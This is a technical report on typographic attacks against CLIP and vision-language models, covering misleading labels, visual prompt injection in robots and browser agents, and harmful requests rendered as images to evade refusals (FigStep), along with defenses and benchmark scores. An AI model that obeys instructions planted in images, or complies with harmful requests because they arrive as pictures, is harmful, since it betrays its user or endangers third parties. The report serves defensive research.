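# Defenses against typographic attacks in vision-language systems

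## Misleading labels, embedded instructions and rendered requests

A typographic attack is readable text that someone places in an image to change what a model perceives, says or does. The text doesn't need to be disguised, and a person can usually read it as easily as the model can. The targets are systems that handle images and language together. Some only sort pictures into categories. Others are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and write text in reply. Developers now use VLMs to build robots with cameras and browser agents, which operate a computer from its screen. Defenses against typographic attacks aim to stop the planted text from having any influence while leaving the model able to read everything else. Preserving that ability is the hard part, because a model that couldn't read text would resist nearly every such attack but would be useless for receipts,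 charts, road signs and medicine bottles.

### Three kinds of planted text

A misleading label names or describes something wrongly, such as "iPod" on an apple. Usually a third party puts it there, but it can be accidental, as on a biscuit tin full of sewing thread. It harms whoever relies on the model's answer. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies household robotics, where a false name on a sticker can send a robot to the wrong object. A model asked about the object should name it as if the label were not there.

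An embedded instruction, also called visual prompt injection, is a command that a third party places in an image that a model processes for someone else. It might appear on a web page that an agent is reading for its user, or on a wall in front of a robot. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) cites CHAI, an attack in which text in the scene redirects what a robot does. The attack harms the user, whose task the model drops in favor of the third party's. Here the model often has to read the text, because the user may have asked about the page that contains it. The model may report that the page contains a command, but it should not carry the command out.

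A rendered request is a user's own request, submitted as an image of text instead of typed. Users often do this to avoid a refusal, but a pupil who uploads a photo of an exercise sheet without comment has also made a rendered request. When the request is an attack, the user is the attacker, and the people harmed are those outside the conversation whom the answer could be used against. The system should respond as it would if the same words were typed, refusing harmful requests and helping as usual with the rest.

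| Kind | Who places the text | Who is harmed | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading label | A third party, or nobody on purpose | Whoever relies on the answer | Disregard the label when naming the object |
| Embedded instruction | A third party | The user | Read it, do not obey it |
| Rendered request | The user | People outside the conversation | Read it, and refuse if it is harmful |

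None of these remedies can replace another. A model that ignores all writing will name the apple correctly but can't translate a letter that a user uploads. A model that never acts on text in an image is safe from a stranger's command but won't complete the pupil's exercise sheet. Refusal training doesn't help with the apple, since "iPod" is not a dangerous word and nobody has made a request. The image alone may not be enough to tell which case a model is facing, because the same sentence in the same picture is an embedded instruction if a stranger wrote it and a rendered request if the user did.

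The literature does not always distinguish these cases. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) does so in its survey of earlier attacks. It lists FigStep, by Gong and colleagues, as a way of turning harmful requests into images that get past refusals learned on typed text, and separately lists a study by Kimura and colleagues in which text in the image replaces the user's task with another. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) uses the term "typographic prompt injection" and opens with the danger to browser agents, but its experiment tests rendered requests. It presents 1,000 adversarial prompts as images and counts how often a model complies with the harmful request. It also tests the same prompts as typed text and calls the difference between the two compliance rates the modality gap. A low compliance rate on the images is evidence that a model refuses its own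 user, but hardly any evidence about whether it would obey instructions on a stranger's web page.

### How CLIP matches pictures to captions

Researchers first identified typographic attacks in CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (long lists of numbers) in a shared space. It is trained on pictures with their captions. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nothing in this objective makes the model learn objects and ignore writing. The model learns whatever helps match a picture to its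 caption, and words visible in the picture presumably help a good deal.

The trained model can then sort pictures into categories for which it never had labeled examples, which is why researchers call the procedure zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per category, typically "a photo of a" followed by the category's name. The text encoder turns the captions into vectors w₁ to wₙ, and the image encoder turns the picture into a vector x. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, write the probability of category i as

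$$p(y=i \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{x})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(\cos(\mathbf{w}_j,\mathbf{x})/\tau\right)}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. CLIP learns the temperature τ during training, and a small τ magnifies small differences between scores. In practice, τ is very small. For example, *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) multiplies the cosine by 100, which is equivalent to setting τ to 0.01.

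In an invented example, CLIP compares a photograph of a mug with only two captions, and the cosine similarity is 0.27 for "a photo of a mug" and 0.24 for "a photo of a clock". Multiplied by 100, these become scores of 27 and 24, so the odds are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, and CLIP gives "mug" a probability of 95%. If someone sticks a note reading "clock" on the mug and the similarities move to 0.26 and 0.29, CLIP gives "clock" 95%. Because a shift of a few hundredths is enough to reverse the answer, CLIP can be confidently wrong even when the image vector still represents the mug.

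### The discovery of 2021

The finding goes back to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a study of individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder. Many of these neurons responded to a concept in whatever form it appeared. One fired for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Since a word can activate the same neuron as the thing it names, CLIP might treat a word in a picture as the thing itself. According to the paper's record of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read and proposed attacks with text as a line of research, and Chelsea Voss then tested them.

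*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that deliberately mislabeling common household items by hand often changed how CLIP classified them. The Decoder reproduced the well-known example of an apple with a handwritten note that CLIP took for an iPod. To measure the success rate, the researchers then automatically added words to 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They counted an attack as successful when the attacker's category became the model's top answer and had not been the top answer already. The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time, but others did much worse, including one that succeeded on 36.4% of the pictures, so the effect depended heavily on the word. The listed rates come from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image features without using its captions. This matters for defenses because it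 places at least part of the problem in the image encoder, not only in the comparison with captions.

The article likens the effect to the Stroop test, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. The mismatch makes people slow down and make more mistakes. CLIP also makes mistakes, but it cannot slow down. In its own account of the work, OpenAI stressed that the attack requires only pen and paper.

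CLIP's softmax divides all its probability among the listed captions, and a list of bare object names has no entry for a mug with the word "clock" on it. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) added such captions, so that CLIP could choose between a picture of a cat with "dog" written on it and a picture of the word itself. They report that CLIP then almost entirely avoided the error of choosing the written word over the object. They conclude that the encoder extracts both the object and the word, and that the poor choice of captions causes the error. If they are right, the image vector already contains the information a defense needs, and the defense has to select it.

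### From CLIP to models that write answers

A VLM generates a reply instead of choosing from a list, and it usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors. A projection layer, or another small network, converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted vectors and the user's typed question and writes its answer one piece of text at a time. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) notes that many current VLMs use CLIP-trained image encoders. A weakness found in a classifier in 2021 is therefore still relevant to conversational models.

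This design has no separate step for reading text, such as optical character recognition (OCR), in which software finds text in an image and turns it into characters that another program can search, filter or delete. A VLM can read without OCR. The image's vectors reach the language model in their own block, but nothing in that block separates written words from depicted things, or a shop sign from a command. Several defenses run OCR before the model to restore that separation.

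When a VLM is shown the earlier mug with its note that reads "clock" and asked what object this is, the right answer is a mug. The image vectors carry evidence for both a ceramic vessel with a handle and the word "clock", and the language model has to weigh the two in light of the question. If it answers "a clock", the attack has worked. But if the question about the same photograph is "What does it say?", the right answer is "clock", and "a mug" is wrong. Painting over the note before the model sees it prevents the first error but makes the second question unanswerable, while leaving the picture alone keeps the second question answerable but risks the first error. The desired behavior is selective reading, where the model uses text in an image only when the question depends on it.

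*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a language model can compensate for an encoder that is easily misled by text in images. It tested versions of LLaVA, an open family of VLMs, that share a single CLIP encoder from OpenAI. As a standalone classifier, that encoder scored 99.2% on clean pictures and 33.9% on attacked ones. On the attacked pictures, LLaVA scored 58.0% with a 13-billion-parameter language model and 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one. Among larger commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.1% and GPT-4o 96.8%. The classifier's scores are not fully comparable with the VLMs', because the classifier compares vectors while the VLMs answer a multiple-choice question. But the gap between the two LLaVA versions can't come from the encoder design, which they share. In a preliminary test, using a less susceptible encoder in the same VLM brought no clear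 gain in robustness and lowered overall performance.

### The test sets

Studies of defenses repeatedly use six datasets of attacked images. The sizes of the first four come from a count by Westerhoff and colleagues, and the sizes of the last two are for the versions Lu and colleagues used.

| Test set | Size | Where the false text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangling | 180 images, 20 objects, 8 words | Real labels in photographed scenes |
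| PAINT | 110 images, 89 objects, 87 words | Real labels in photographed scenes |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 images, 100 objects, 100 words | Real labels in photographed scenes |
| SCAM | 1,162 images, 660 objects, 206 words | Handwritten notes beside real objects |
| SceneTAP | 1,572 image–question pairs | A language model plans text that suits the scene |
| Self-generated attacks | 4,662 image–question pairs | A VLM composes misleading text to fit the context |

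Materzyńska and colleagues (2022) collected the Disentangling images to test their defense of the same name, and Ilharco and colleagues (2022) did the same for PAINT. Azuma and Matsui, who created RTA-100, count only 171 images and 19 categories in the Disentangling set, so different papers may report scores on slightly different versions of it.

SCAM has the most useful design. Nine people photographed objects at home, in shops and in traffic, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word. Westerhoff and colleagues made two more versions of every picture. NoSCAM covers the writing with the note's color, and SynthSCAM puts the word back digitally. Because the object, the light and the note stay the same, any difference in accuracy between NoSCAM and SCAM comes from the word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of about 26 percentage points on SCAM and 36 on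 SynthSCAM. The team considers SCAM and SynthSCAM closely aligned. They may be for ranking models, but ten points is a real difference, so a defense tested only on digital text has been tested against a somewhat different attack from handwriting.

The SCAM test offers a model two answers, the object and the false word, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's encoder scored 33.9%, well below chance, and chose the written word over the object on about two pictures in three.

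All six collections test misleading labels, so even good scores on all of them don't show how a defense would handle commands or harmful requests.

### How to score a defense

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's goal is met. With N attacked inputs, and gᵢ = 1 when the attack on input i succeeds,

$$\text{Attack success rate} = 100\,\frac{|\{i : g_i = 1\}|}{N}$$

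With a misleading label, the attacker wants the model to give the false name; with an embedded instruction, to carry out the command; and with a rendered request, to give a harmful answer. Evaluating rendered requests requires judging whether an answer counts as compliance, and Balakrishnan and colleagues used GPT-4o for this.

Lu and colleagues define the next two measures for questions with a known right answer. For each picture i, let cᵢ be 1 if the model is right on the clean picture, aᵢ be 1 if it is right on the attacked picture without a defense, and dᵢ be 1 if it is right on the attacked picture with a defense. Each is 0 otherwise. Recovery rate is the share of errors caused by the attack that the defense corrects. Harm rate is the share of correct answers on attacked pictures that the defense turns into errors. The product cᵢ(1 − aᵢ) is 1 if the attack turned a right answer wrong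 and 0 otherwise, so adding it up over all pictures gives the number of errors the attack caused.

$$\text{Recovery rate} = 100\,\frac{\sum_i c_i\,(1-a_i)\,d_i}{\sum_i c_i\,(1-a_i)}$$

$$\text{Harm rate} = 100\,\frac{\sum_i a_i\,(1-d_i)}{\sum_i a_i}$$

Here is an invented set of ten photographs of household objects, each of which also gets an attacked version with a false word added.

| Pictures | Clean | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, with defense |
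|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong, some other object |
| 5, 6, 7 | right | the false word | right |
| 8, 9 | right | the false word | the false word |
| 10 | wrong, some other object | wrong, some other object | wrong, some other object |

Without the defense, the attack succeeds on pictures 5 to 9, a rate of 50%. With the defense, it succeeds only on pictures 8 and 9, a rate of 20%. The defense corrects three of the five errors the attack caused, so the recovery rate is 60%. This figure excludes picture 10, which the model got wrong before the attack. The model answered four of the attacked pictures correctly without the defense, but with it gets one of them, picture 4, wrong, so the harm rate is 25%. Accuracy on the attacked pictures rises from 40% to 60%. Accuracy gains only 20 points while attack success drops by 30 because the defense adds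 the error on picture 4.

Recovery rate and harm rate have different denominators, so one can't be subtracted from the other, and how much each one matters depends on the model. GPT-4o lost about 2.7 points to SCAM. A defense with a 60% recovery rate would recover roughly 1.6 of those points, but a 2% harm rate would lose 1.9, leaving the model worse off than with no defense. For the OpenAI encoder that lost 65 points, the same defense would produce a large net gain.

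Retention measures the cost to legitimate reading. It is the score on clean text-reading tasks with the defense, M₁, as a percentage of the score without it, M₀:

$$\text{Retention} = 100\,\frac{M_1}{M_0}$$

Lu and colleagues average the scores on TextVQA and ST-VQA, two collections of questions about text in photographs, using 500 questions from each. For the invented set, suppose that each of the ten objects carries its maker's name and that the model is asked for that name on the clean pictures. It reads eight names correctly without the defense and six with it, so retention is 75%. Because retention is a ratio, it doesn't show how well the model read without the defense. A model that reads only two names in ten, with or without the defense, has a retention of 100%.

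## Learned prefixes that make class names resist written words

Cheng and colleagues' experiment with extra captions suggests a defense that takes little compute. If CLIP's image vector records both the mug and the word stuck on it, a developer can leave the image encoder alone and change the captions to match the mug rather than the word. Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix, published a year earlier, works this way. They trained one artificial word, rather than writing better captions by hand, and put it in front of every class name, so "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog".

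### One new entry in the vocabulary

CLIP's text encoder first looks up a vector for each word of a caption in a table. Defense-Prefix adds one new vector to this table, which starts as random numbers. Training adjusts only this vector, so the weights of both encoders stay frozen.

For training, Azuma and Matsui took pictures from 100 randomly chosen ImageNet categories and made a copy of each with the name of a wrong category written on it, such as "bird" on a picture of a dog. For each category, they computed two vectors, **w**ᵢ from the plain caption and **w**ᵢᴰᴾ from the caption with the prefix. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, which are penalties for undesired output.

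The defense loss applies to the attacked picture, whose vector is x̄. CLIP classifies it with the prefixed captions, using the same softmax as before, which gives the probabilities p⁰:

$$L_0 = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} l_j \log p^0(y=j)$$

Here lⱼ is 1 for the right category and 0 for all others, so L₀ is minus the logarithm of the probability CLIP assigns to the right category. Minimizing L₀ protects recognition under attack, because L₀ is small only when CLIP gives "dog" a high probability despite the written "bird".

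The identity loss applies to the clean picture. CLIP classifies it once with the plain captions, which gives the probabilities p¹, and once with the prefixed captions, which gives p²:

$$L_1 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p^1(y=j)\,\log\frac{p^1(y=j)}{p^2(y=j)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Minimizing it protects the ordinary meanings of the class names. The target is CLIP's own output rather than the true label, so this also preserves CLIP's mistakes on clean pictures. The total loss is L = L₀ + λL₁, with λ set to 3.

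Azuma and Matsui also trained the token with each loss removed in turn. Removing the identity loss lowered average accuracy on clean pictures from 60.9% to 55.4%. Without the defense loss, accuracy on pictures with digitally added words was 35.2%, barely above unmodified CLIP's 34.6%. The exact balance between the losses seems to matter little, since values of λ between 2 and 4 gave similar results.

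### What a caption can change when the picture's vector is fixed

The prefix has no effect on the image encoder, so an attacked picture has exactly the same vector with the defense as without it. What changes is the comparison. For two categories, the softmax reduces to

$$\log\frac{p(\text{mug})}{p(\text{iPod})} = \frac{\cos(\mathbf{w}_{\text{mug}},\mathbf{x}) - \cos(\mathbf{w}_{\text{iPod}},\mathbf{x})}{\tau}$$

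and a defense can reverse the answer by moving the two caption vectors while x stays put.

In an example with invented numbers, a mug has a label that reads "iPod", and the similarities are 0.24 for "mug" and 0.27 for "iPod". At a temperature of 0.01, CLIP gives "iPod" about 95%, as it did "clock" in the earlier example. If the prefix changes the similarities to 0.25 for "mug" and 0.235 for "iPod", the difference divided by the temperature is 1.5 in favor of "mug". That gives "mug" odds of about 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, and the defense loss for this picture falls from 3.05 to 0.20.

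The same token has to produce such a shift for every class name. This is possible if the caption vector for "iPod" partly matches the look of the device and partly that of the written word, and the token weakens the second match. Azuma and Matsui looked for this effect by connecting CLIP to an image generator that produces pictures to fit a caption. Pictures generated from plain captions such as "peas" and "corn" often contained the words themselves. When the token was added, the pictures still showed the right things, but the lettering became nonsense strings. The samples are few, but they fit the explanation well.

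The token works best directly before the class name and almost as well at the start of the caption. Placing it at the end lowers accuracy on photographs of real labels from 64.5% to 55.7%. Azuma and Matsui don't explain the drop, but the reason is probably that CLIP's text encoder lets each word draw only on the words before it, so a token at the end can't change how the encoder processes the class name.

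Adding more tokens to the prefix reduced accuracy. With two tokens, accuracy on the photographs fell by about four points, and with three, clean accuracy fell to 47.3%, far below that of unmodified CLIP.

If the written word has removed the evidence for the mug from the image vector, no caption for "mug" can recover it, however it is worded.

### Accuracy on clean and attacked pictures

Azuma and Matsui compared their token with two earlier defenses, the projection by Materzyńska and colleagues and PAINT, which partly retrains the image encoder. Both defenses change what CLIP computes from an image. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two columns are averages over the same ten image collections, first without and then with digitally added words. The last column is an average over three sets of photographed labels (Disentangling, PAINT's own test set and RTA-100).

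| Method | Clean | Digital words | Photographed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.55 | 34.59 | 46.82 |
| Projection | 49.50 | 37.44 | 63.61 |
| PAINT | 59.63 | 49.93 | 55.00 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91 | 44.20 | 64.52 |

Changing one vector lowers accuracy by 0.64 points on clean pictures but raises it by 9.6 points on digital words and 17.7 on photographed labels. The digital words had lowered CLIP's accuracy by 27 points, so the prefix recovers a little over a third of the loss. PAINT recovers more of it but does worse on the photographs. Azuma and Matsui take this as a sign that their method copes better with changes in how the text looks.

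The average gain of 17.7 points counts each of the three sets equally, although RTA-100 has 1,000 pictures and the other two together have fewer than 300. The gain was 28.7 points on the Disentangling set, 13.6 on PAINT's and 10.8 on RTA-100. Weighted by the number of pictures, the average is about 13 points. On RTA-100, the largest and most varied of the three, CLIP with the prefix still gets 42% of the pictures wrong. It would presumably get some of those wrong without any label, but there are no scores for the same objects with the labels removed.

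Accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly on average, but it fell more on some datasets. It dropped from 44.6% to 40.6% on a texture dataset and from 66.3% to 63.8% on flowers, while ImageNet accuracy rose by half a point. Since the training pictures came from ImageNet, a developer with unusual categories should expect to measure the loss again.

*Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) uses Defense-Prefix as a baseline but takes the baseline scores from Azuma and Matsui's paper, so the matching scores don't independently confirm the original results. This report discusses later head-to-head tests alongside the defenses that switch off attention heads.

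These experiments don't measure how much the prefix impairs legitimate reading, because none of the tasks requires CLIP to read. A token that stops "iPod" from matching the written word should make CLIP worse at tasks such as finding photographs of signs by their text, but a developer can omit the token for those searches. The prefix doesn't change the image vectors, so a photo library that has stored millions of them can use plain captions for one query and prefixed captions for the next. Retraining the image encoder would require computing all the vectors again.

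### The same token in an object detector

RegionCLIP is a detector that proposes regions of a picture and compares each with a list of captions. Its image encoder is a fine-tuned version of CLIP's. Azuma and Matsui trained a token on the matching version of CLIP and added it to RegionCLIP's captions without further training. They tested it on two standard collections, COCO and LVIS, after adding a false word inside the box around each object. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

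| Collection | Source of the boxes | Clean, without and with prefix | Attacked, without and with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Correct boxes given | 65.5, 65.6 | 25.0, 41.0 |
| COCO | Detector's own proposals | 29.6, 29.6 | 11.0, 14.4 |
| LVIS | Correct boxes given | 50.2, 49.9 | 31.9, 38.1 |
| LVIS | Detector's own proposals | 11.1, 11.3 | 5.17, 6.25 |

The token clearly transfers to object detection and barely lowers performance on clean images. But the 16-point gain on COCO reported in the paper's introduction comes from the easier setting, in which the detector is given the location of every object. When the detector has to find the objects itself, as it would in use, the token recovers 3.4 of the 18.6 points lost to the attack.

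### Why the method needs a list of names

Defense-Prefix needs a class name to precede, so it suits classifiers, detectors and robots that look for objects from a known list. For example, the simulated household robot in *Not What You Asked For* uses CLIP to compare each detected object with the name of the goal, and accepts the match if the similarity passes a threshold. The prefix could go before that name, but the developer would have to choose a new threshold. Training with a softmax controls only the differences between similarities, so the prefix could shift them all by the same amount without changing the training loss.

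The method does not work for open-ended questions such as "What is on the table?", because the VLM has no list of candidate captions in which to insert the prefix. A VLM also usually lacks the CLIP text encoder for which Azuma and Matsui trained their token. The question "Is this a mug or an iPod?" would supply class names, but the language model has its own vocabulary, so it would need a newly trained token.

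Soft prompts are vectors that a developer trains and inserts among the vectors of ordinary words, while the model's weights stay frozen. Most users can't add them to a commercial VLM, because it accepts text and images from outside but not vectors. Lu and colleagues raise this objection to all defenses that require training or internal access. A provider could still add the vectors on its own servers.

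### Soft prompts for models that write answers

The closest counterpart to Defense-Prefix for generative models is a defense against rendered requests. In *The Safety Reminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained four tokens to make a VLM refuse harmful requests, with a second loss that rewards normal answers to harmless ones. A small classifier checks the model's internal state every 16 tokens of the reply. If it classifies the reply as harmful, the system inserts the learned tokens into the reply, rather than before the question, to make the model reassess the reply. For comparison, the team also trained an ordinary soft prompt that goes before every input.

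They tested both on FigStep, which presents harmful requests as text in images. The reading score below comes from the part of MM-Vet, a general test of VLMs, that requires reading text in pictures. All other numbers are percentages.

| Model and defense | FigStep attack success | Reading score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 79.7 | 21.9 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary soft prompt | 3.7 | 24.1 | 3.2 |
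| Safety Reminder | 1.4 | 21.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 34.0 | 63.4 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary soft prompt | 0.0 | 19.5 | 17.4 |
| Safety Reminder | 0.0 | 58.9 | 4.6 |

On Qwen2-VL, the better of the two models at reading text, the ordinary soft prompt stops every attack but has a retention of only 31%, compared with 93% for the Safety Reminder. The two defenses would look equally good from the first column alone. Tang and colleagues attribute the soft prompt's low retention to overfitting on a small training set. The model's other abilities also fell sharply, so the tokens did not specifically suppress reading.

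A learned prompt can also consist of pixels. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the picture slightly and surrounds it with a trained border, which it combines with a hand-written safety instruction. On FigStep, LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 43.0% of the harmful requests with no defense, 44.2% with the instruction alone and 84.2% with both, so nearly all of the gain came from the border. On Qwen2-VL, the instruction alone already reached 96.8%, and the border added 2.4 points, while the reading score fell from 67.6 without a defense to 62.2. A border trained on the LLaVA model and moved to three other VLMs added at most 3 points on FigStep over the instruction alone, so there is little evidence that one border can work for many models.

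Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, use the pair of losses most similar to Azuma and Matsui's. They train vectors that are inserted between the image and the question. One loss rewards refusals of harmful inputs, and the other, a Kullback–Leibler loss, keeps answers to harmless inputs close to the original ones. On Llama 3.2 Vision, refusals of harmful inputs rose from 25% to 82%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 0.25% to 0.5%. Some of the test data comes from MM-SafetyBench, which includes images of text, but they report results by topic and give no separate score for text in images.

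The evidence on embedded instructions comes from text alone. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five tokens that go before a language model's input to make it ignore commands inside documents. In their largest test of hand-written attacks, the average attack success rate was 0.24% with the tokens, compared with more than 11% for other defenses that leave the model's weights unchanged. Against computer-optimized attacks, the tokens only reduced the success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%. These results may not carry over to commands that reach the model through an image encoder.

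None of these four studies tests a misleading label, the one case Azuma and Matsui designed their token for. If a soft prompt were trained for this case only on attacked pictures with the question "What is this object?", the easiest way to lower the loss would be to ignore all writing. The training set would also need questions about the same pictures that require reading, such as "What does the label say?" With Defense-Prefix, the developer decides when the model should read text and leaves the token out in those cases, but a soft prompt that precedes every question would have to work for both kinds.

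## Projections and retraining that separate reading from recognition

Defense-Prefix changes the captions and leaves the image vector as it is. Two defenses from 2022 change the image vector instead. One multiplies it by a matrix to delete whatever came from writing in the image. The other retrains the image encoder so that writing affects the vector less.

The first of these depends on a claim about how CLIP stores a picture, namely that the image vector **x** is roughly the sum of a visual part **v**, which comes from the objects, and a written part **t**, which comes from the words:

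$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{t}$$

The claim is also that one fixed operation can remove **t** and leave **v** intact for any object and any word. Cheng and colleagues found that the encoder extracts both the object and the word, but this doesn't establish that a fixed operation can separate them. If 3 and 4 are added to make 7, nobody can recover them from the 7 alone. Two vectors can be recovered from their sum only if they always lie along different directions.

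Suppose an image vector has only three numbers, which measure how much the picture looks like a mug, how much it looks like a clock, and how clearly the word "clock" appears in it. A mug with a note reading "clock" gets (3, 0, 4). The caption vector for "mug" is (1, 0, 0), and the one for "clock", which matches both the look of a clock and the written word, is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The picture's cosine similarities are 0.60 with "mug" and 0.64 with "clock", so the attack works. Deleting the third number from every vector changes the similarities to 1 and 0, and the answer becomes "mug". But the picture now has the same vector as a mug with no note, so the model can't use it to read the note.

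In CLIP, no single number is reserved for writing. A developer has to find the right directions by training, and they may not exist.

### The learned projection

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) starts with two experiments. The first used CLIP's image encoder to match photographs to pictures of written category names. CLIP matched 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs from a collection of scenes to the right word, while guessing would succeed less than 0.3% of the time. Its representations of written words and of the things they name therefore overlap. The second experiment used CLIP to match pictures of letter strings to the same strings typed, out of 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 76% of real words, but also for 62% of nonsense strings, which almost certainly weren't in its training photographs. CLIP must therefore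 have some way of reading that doesn't depend on what a word means, and this might be separable from the rest.

Each training example had five items: a photograph, its caption, a picture of a random string on a white background, the same string as text, and the photograph with the string added. Half of the strings were nonsense. These items give six pairs.

| Pairs about the object | Pairs about the writing |
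|---|---|
| Photograph and caption | Picture of the string and typed string |
| Photograph with string, and caption | Photograph with string, and picture of the string |
| Photograph with string, and original photograph | Photograph with string, and typed string |

Both of CLIP's encoders stay frozen. Training adjusts only a matrix W, which turns each vector of 512 numbers into one of 256. Each pair has a loss of the kind used to train CLIP, computed on the vectors that W produces. The full objective is

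$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_1 + L_2 + L_6 - L_3 - L_4 - L_5 + \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{T}\rVert$$

L₁, L₂ and L₆ belong to the pairs about the object, and L₃, L₄ and L₅ to the pairs about the writing. Because of the minus signs, training favors a W that makes written strings hard to match. The last term, with γ set to 0.5, is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. W is then an orthogonal projection, which discards some directions and preserves distances within the rest. Without this term, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

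Materzyńska and colleagues call the result the "forget to spell" model. Their final version keeps only one of the three writing losses. All scores are percentages.

| Test | CLIP | With the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet pictures | 56.7 | 50.4 |
| ImageNet pictures with digital words | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| 180 photographs of real labels | 49.4 | 77.2 |
| Matching pictures of real words to typed words | 76.3 | 1.4 |

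The paper is known for its 28-point gain on photographs. On digital words, the gain is less than 8 points. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy shrinks from 23.7 points to 9.8, but almost half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on clean pictures.

The 180 photographs are a small and repetitive set, and the method does less well on other sets. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP in Mirror*, report that it raises accuracy from 50.0% to 55.5% on PAINT's photographs and from 46.7% to 57.6% on RTA-100, the other two photographed sets that Azuma and Matsui used. On clean pictures, accuracy falls from 84.1% to 55.0% for food photographs but by less than 8 points for ImageNet, which supplied the training photographs.

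Reversing the signs in the objective produces a matrix that keeps the writing and discards the object. This works much better than discarding the writing. With 64 dimensions per image, accuracy at matching real words rises from 76.3% to 91.9%, while ImageNet accuracy falls to 0.2%. On IIIT5K, a collection of words cropped from photographs, a version with 128 dimensions scores 67.7%, against 69.4% for unmodified CLIP. Reading apparently doesn't need most of the embedding space, but removing the ability to read harms object recognition. Some of that harm may occur because the "forget to spell" matrix discards 256 dimensions, far more than reading seems to need.

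Removing more of CLIP's ability to read doesn't make its recognition more robust. When the team left out the last writing loss as well, CLIP could still match 8.5% of real words, but its accuracy was about one percentage point higher on both clean and attacked pictures.

### PAINT and the mixing of old and new weights

*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a general method for repairing CLIP on a task where it does badly, and uses typographic attacks as one case study. PAINT works without locating the part of CLIP's representation that encodes writing. The researchers added wrong category names to pictures from SUN397, a collection of 397 kinds of scene, and fine-tuned the image encoder until it recognized the scenes anyway. They kept the caption vectors frozen, so the model can still take any list of categories.

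Fine-tuning on one task usually makes a model worse at others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. PAINT's remedy is to go only part of the way from the original weights, θ_zs, to the fine-tuned weights, θ_ft:

$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zs}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

The mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the formula applies to each weight in the encoder separately. If a weight was 0.80 before fine-tuning and 0.40 afterwards, then α = 0.25 gives 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. Earlier experiments had found that a network built from such averages often works when the two original networks share part of their training. There is no obvious reason why it should, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights.

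Ilharco and colleagues show their attack results as curves, but they give exact numbers for other repairs made with the same procedure. One of these repairs targets reading house numbers, which a small version of CLIP does poorly.

| α | ImageNet accuracy (%) | House-number accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4 | 31.5 |
| 0.25 | 62.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.5 | 60.5 | 95.2 |
| 0.75 | 55.0 | 97.0 |
| 1 | 47.2 | 97.2 |

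Setting α to 0.25 achieves 71% of the possible gain on the new task and lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 adds 2 points on the new task but lowers ImageNet accuracy by 13.3 points. If both tasks count equally, the best α is about 0.5, where the two scores average 77.9%. A developer who can't accept a 3-point loss on ImageNet can choose a smaller α without retraining. For a typographic patch, the developer makes the same choice between robustness and general accuracy, using accuracy on attacked pictures instead of accuracy on house numbers.

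Whether PAINT makes a model read more or less depends entirely on the fine-tuning data. With house numbers, it taught CLIP to read, which shows that the method has no built-in tendency to suppress reading.

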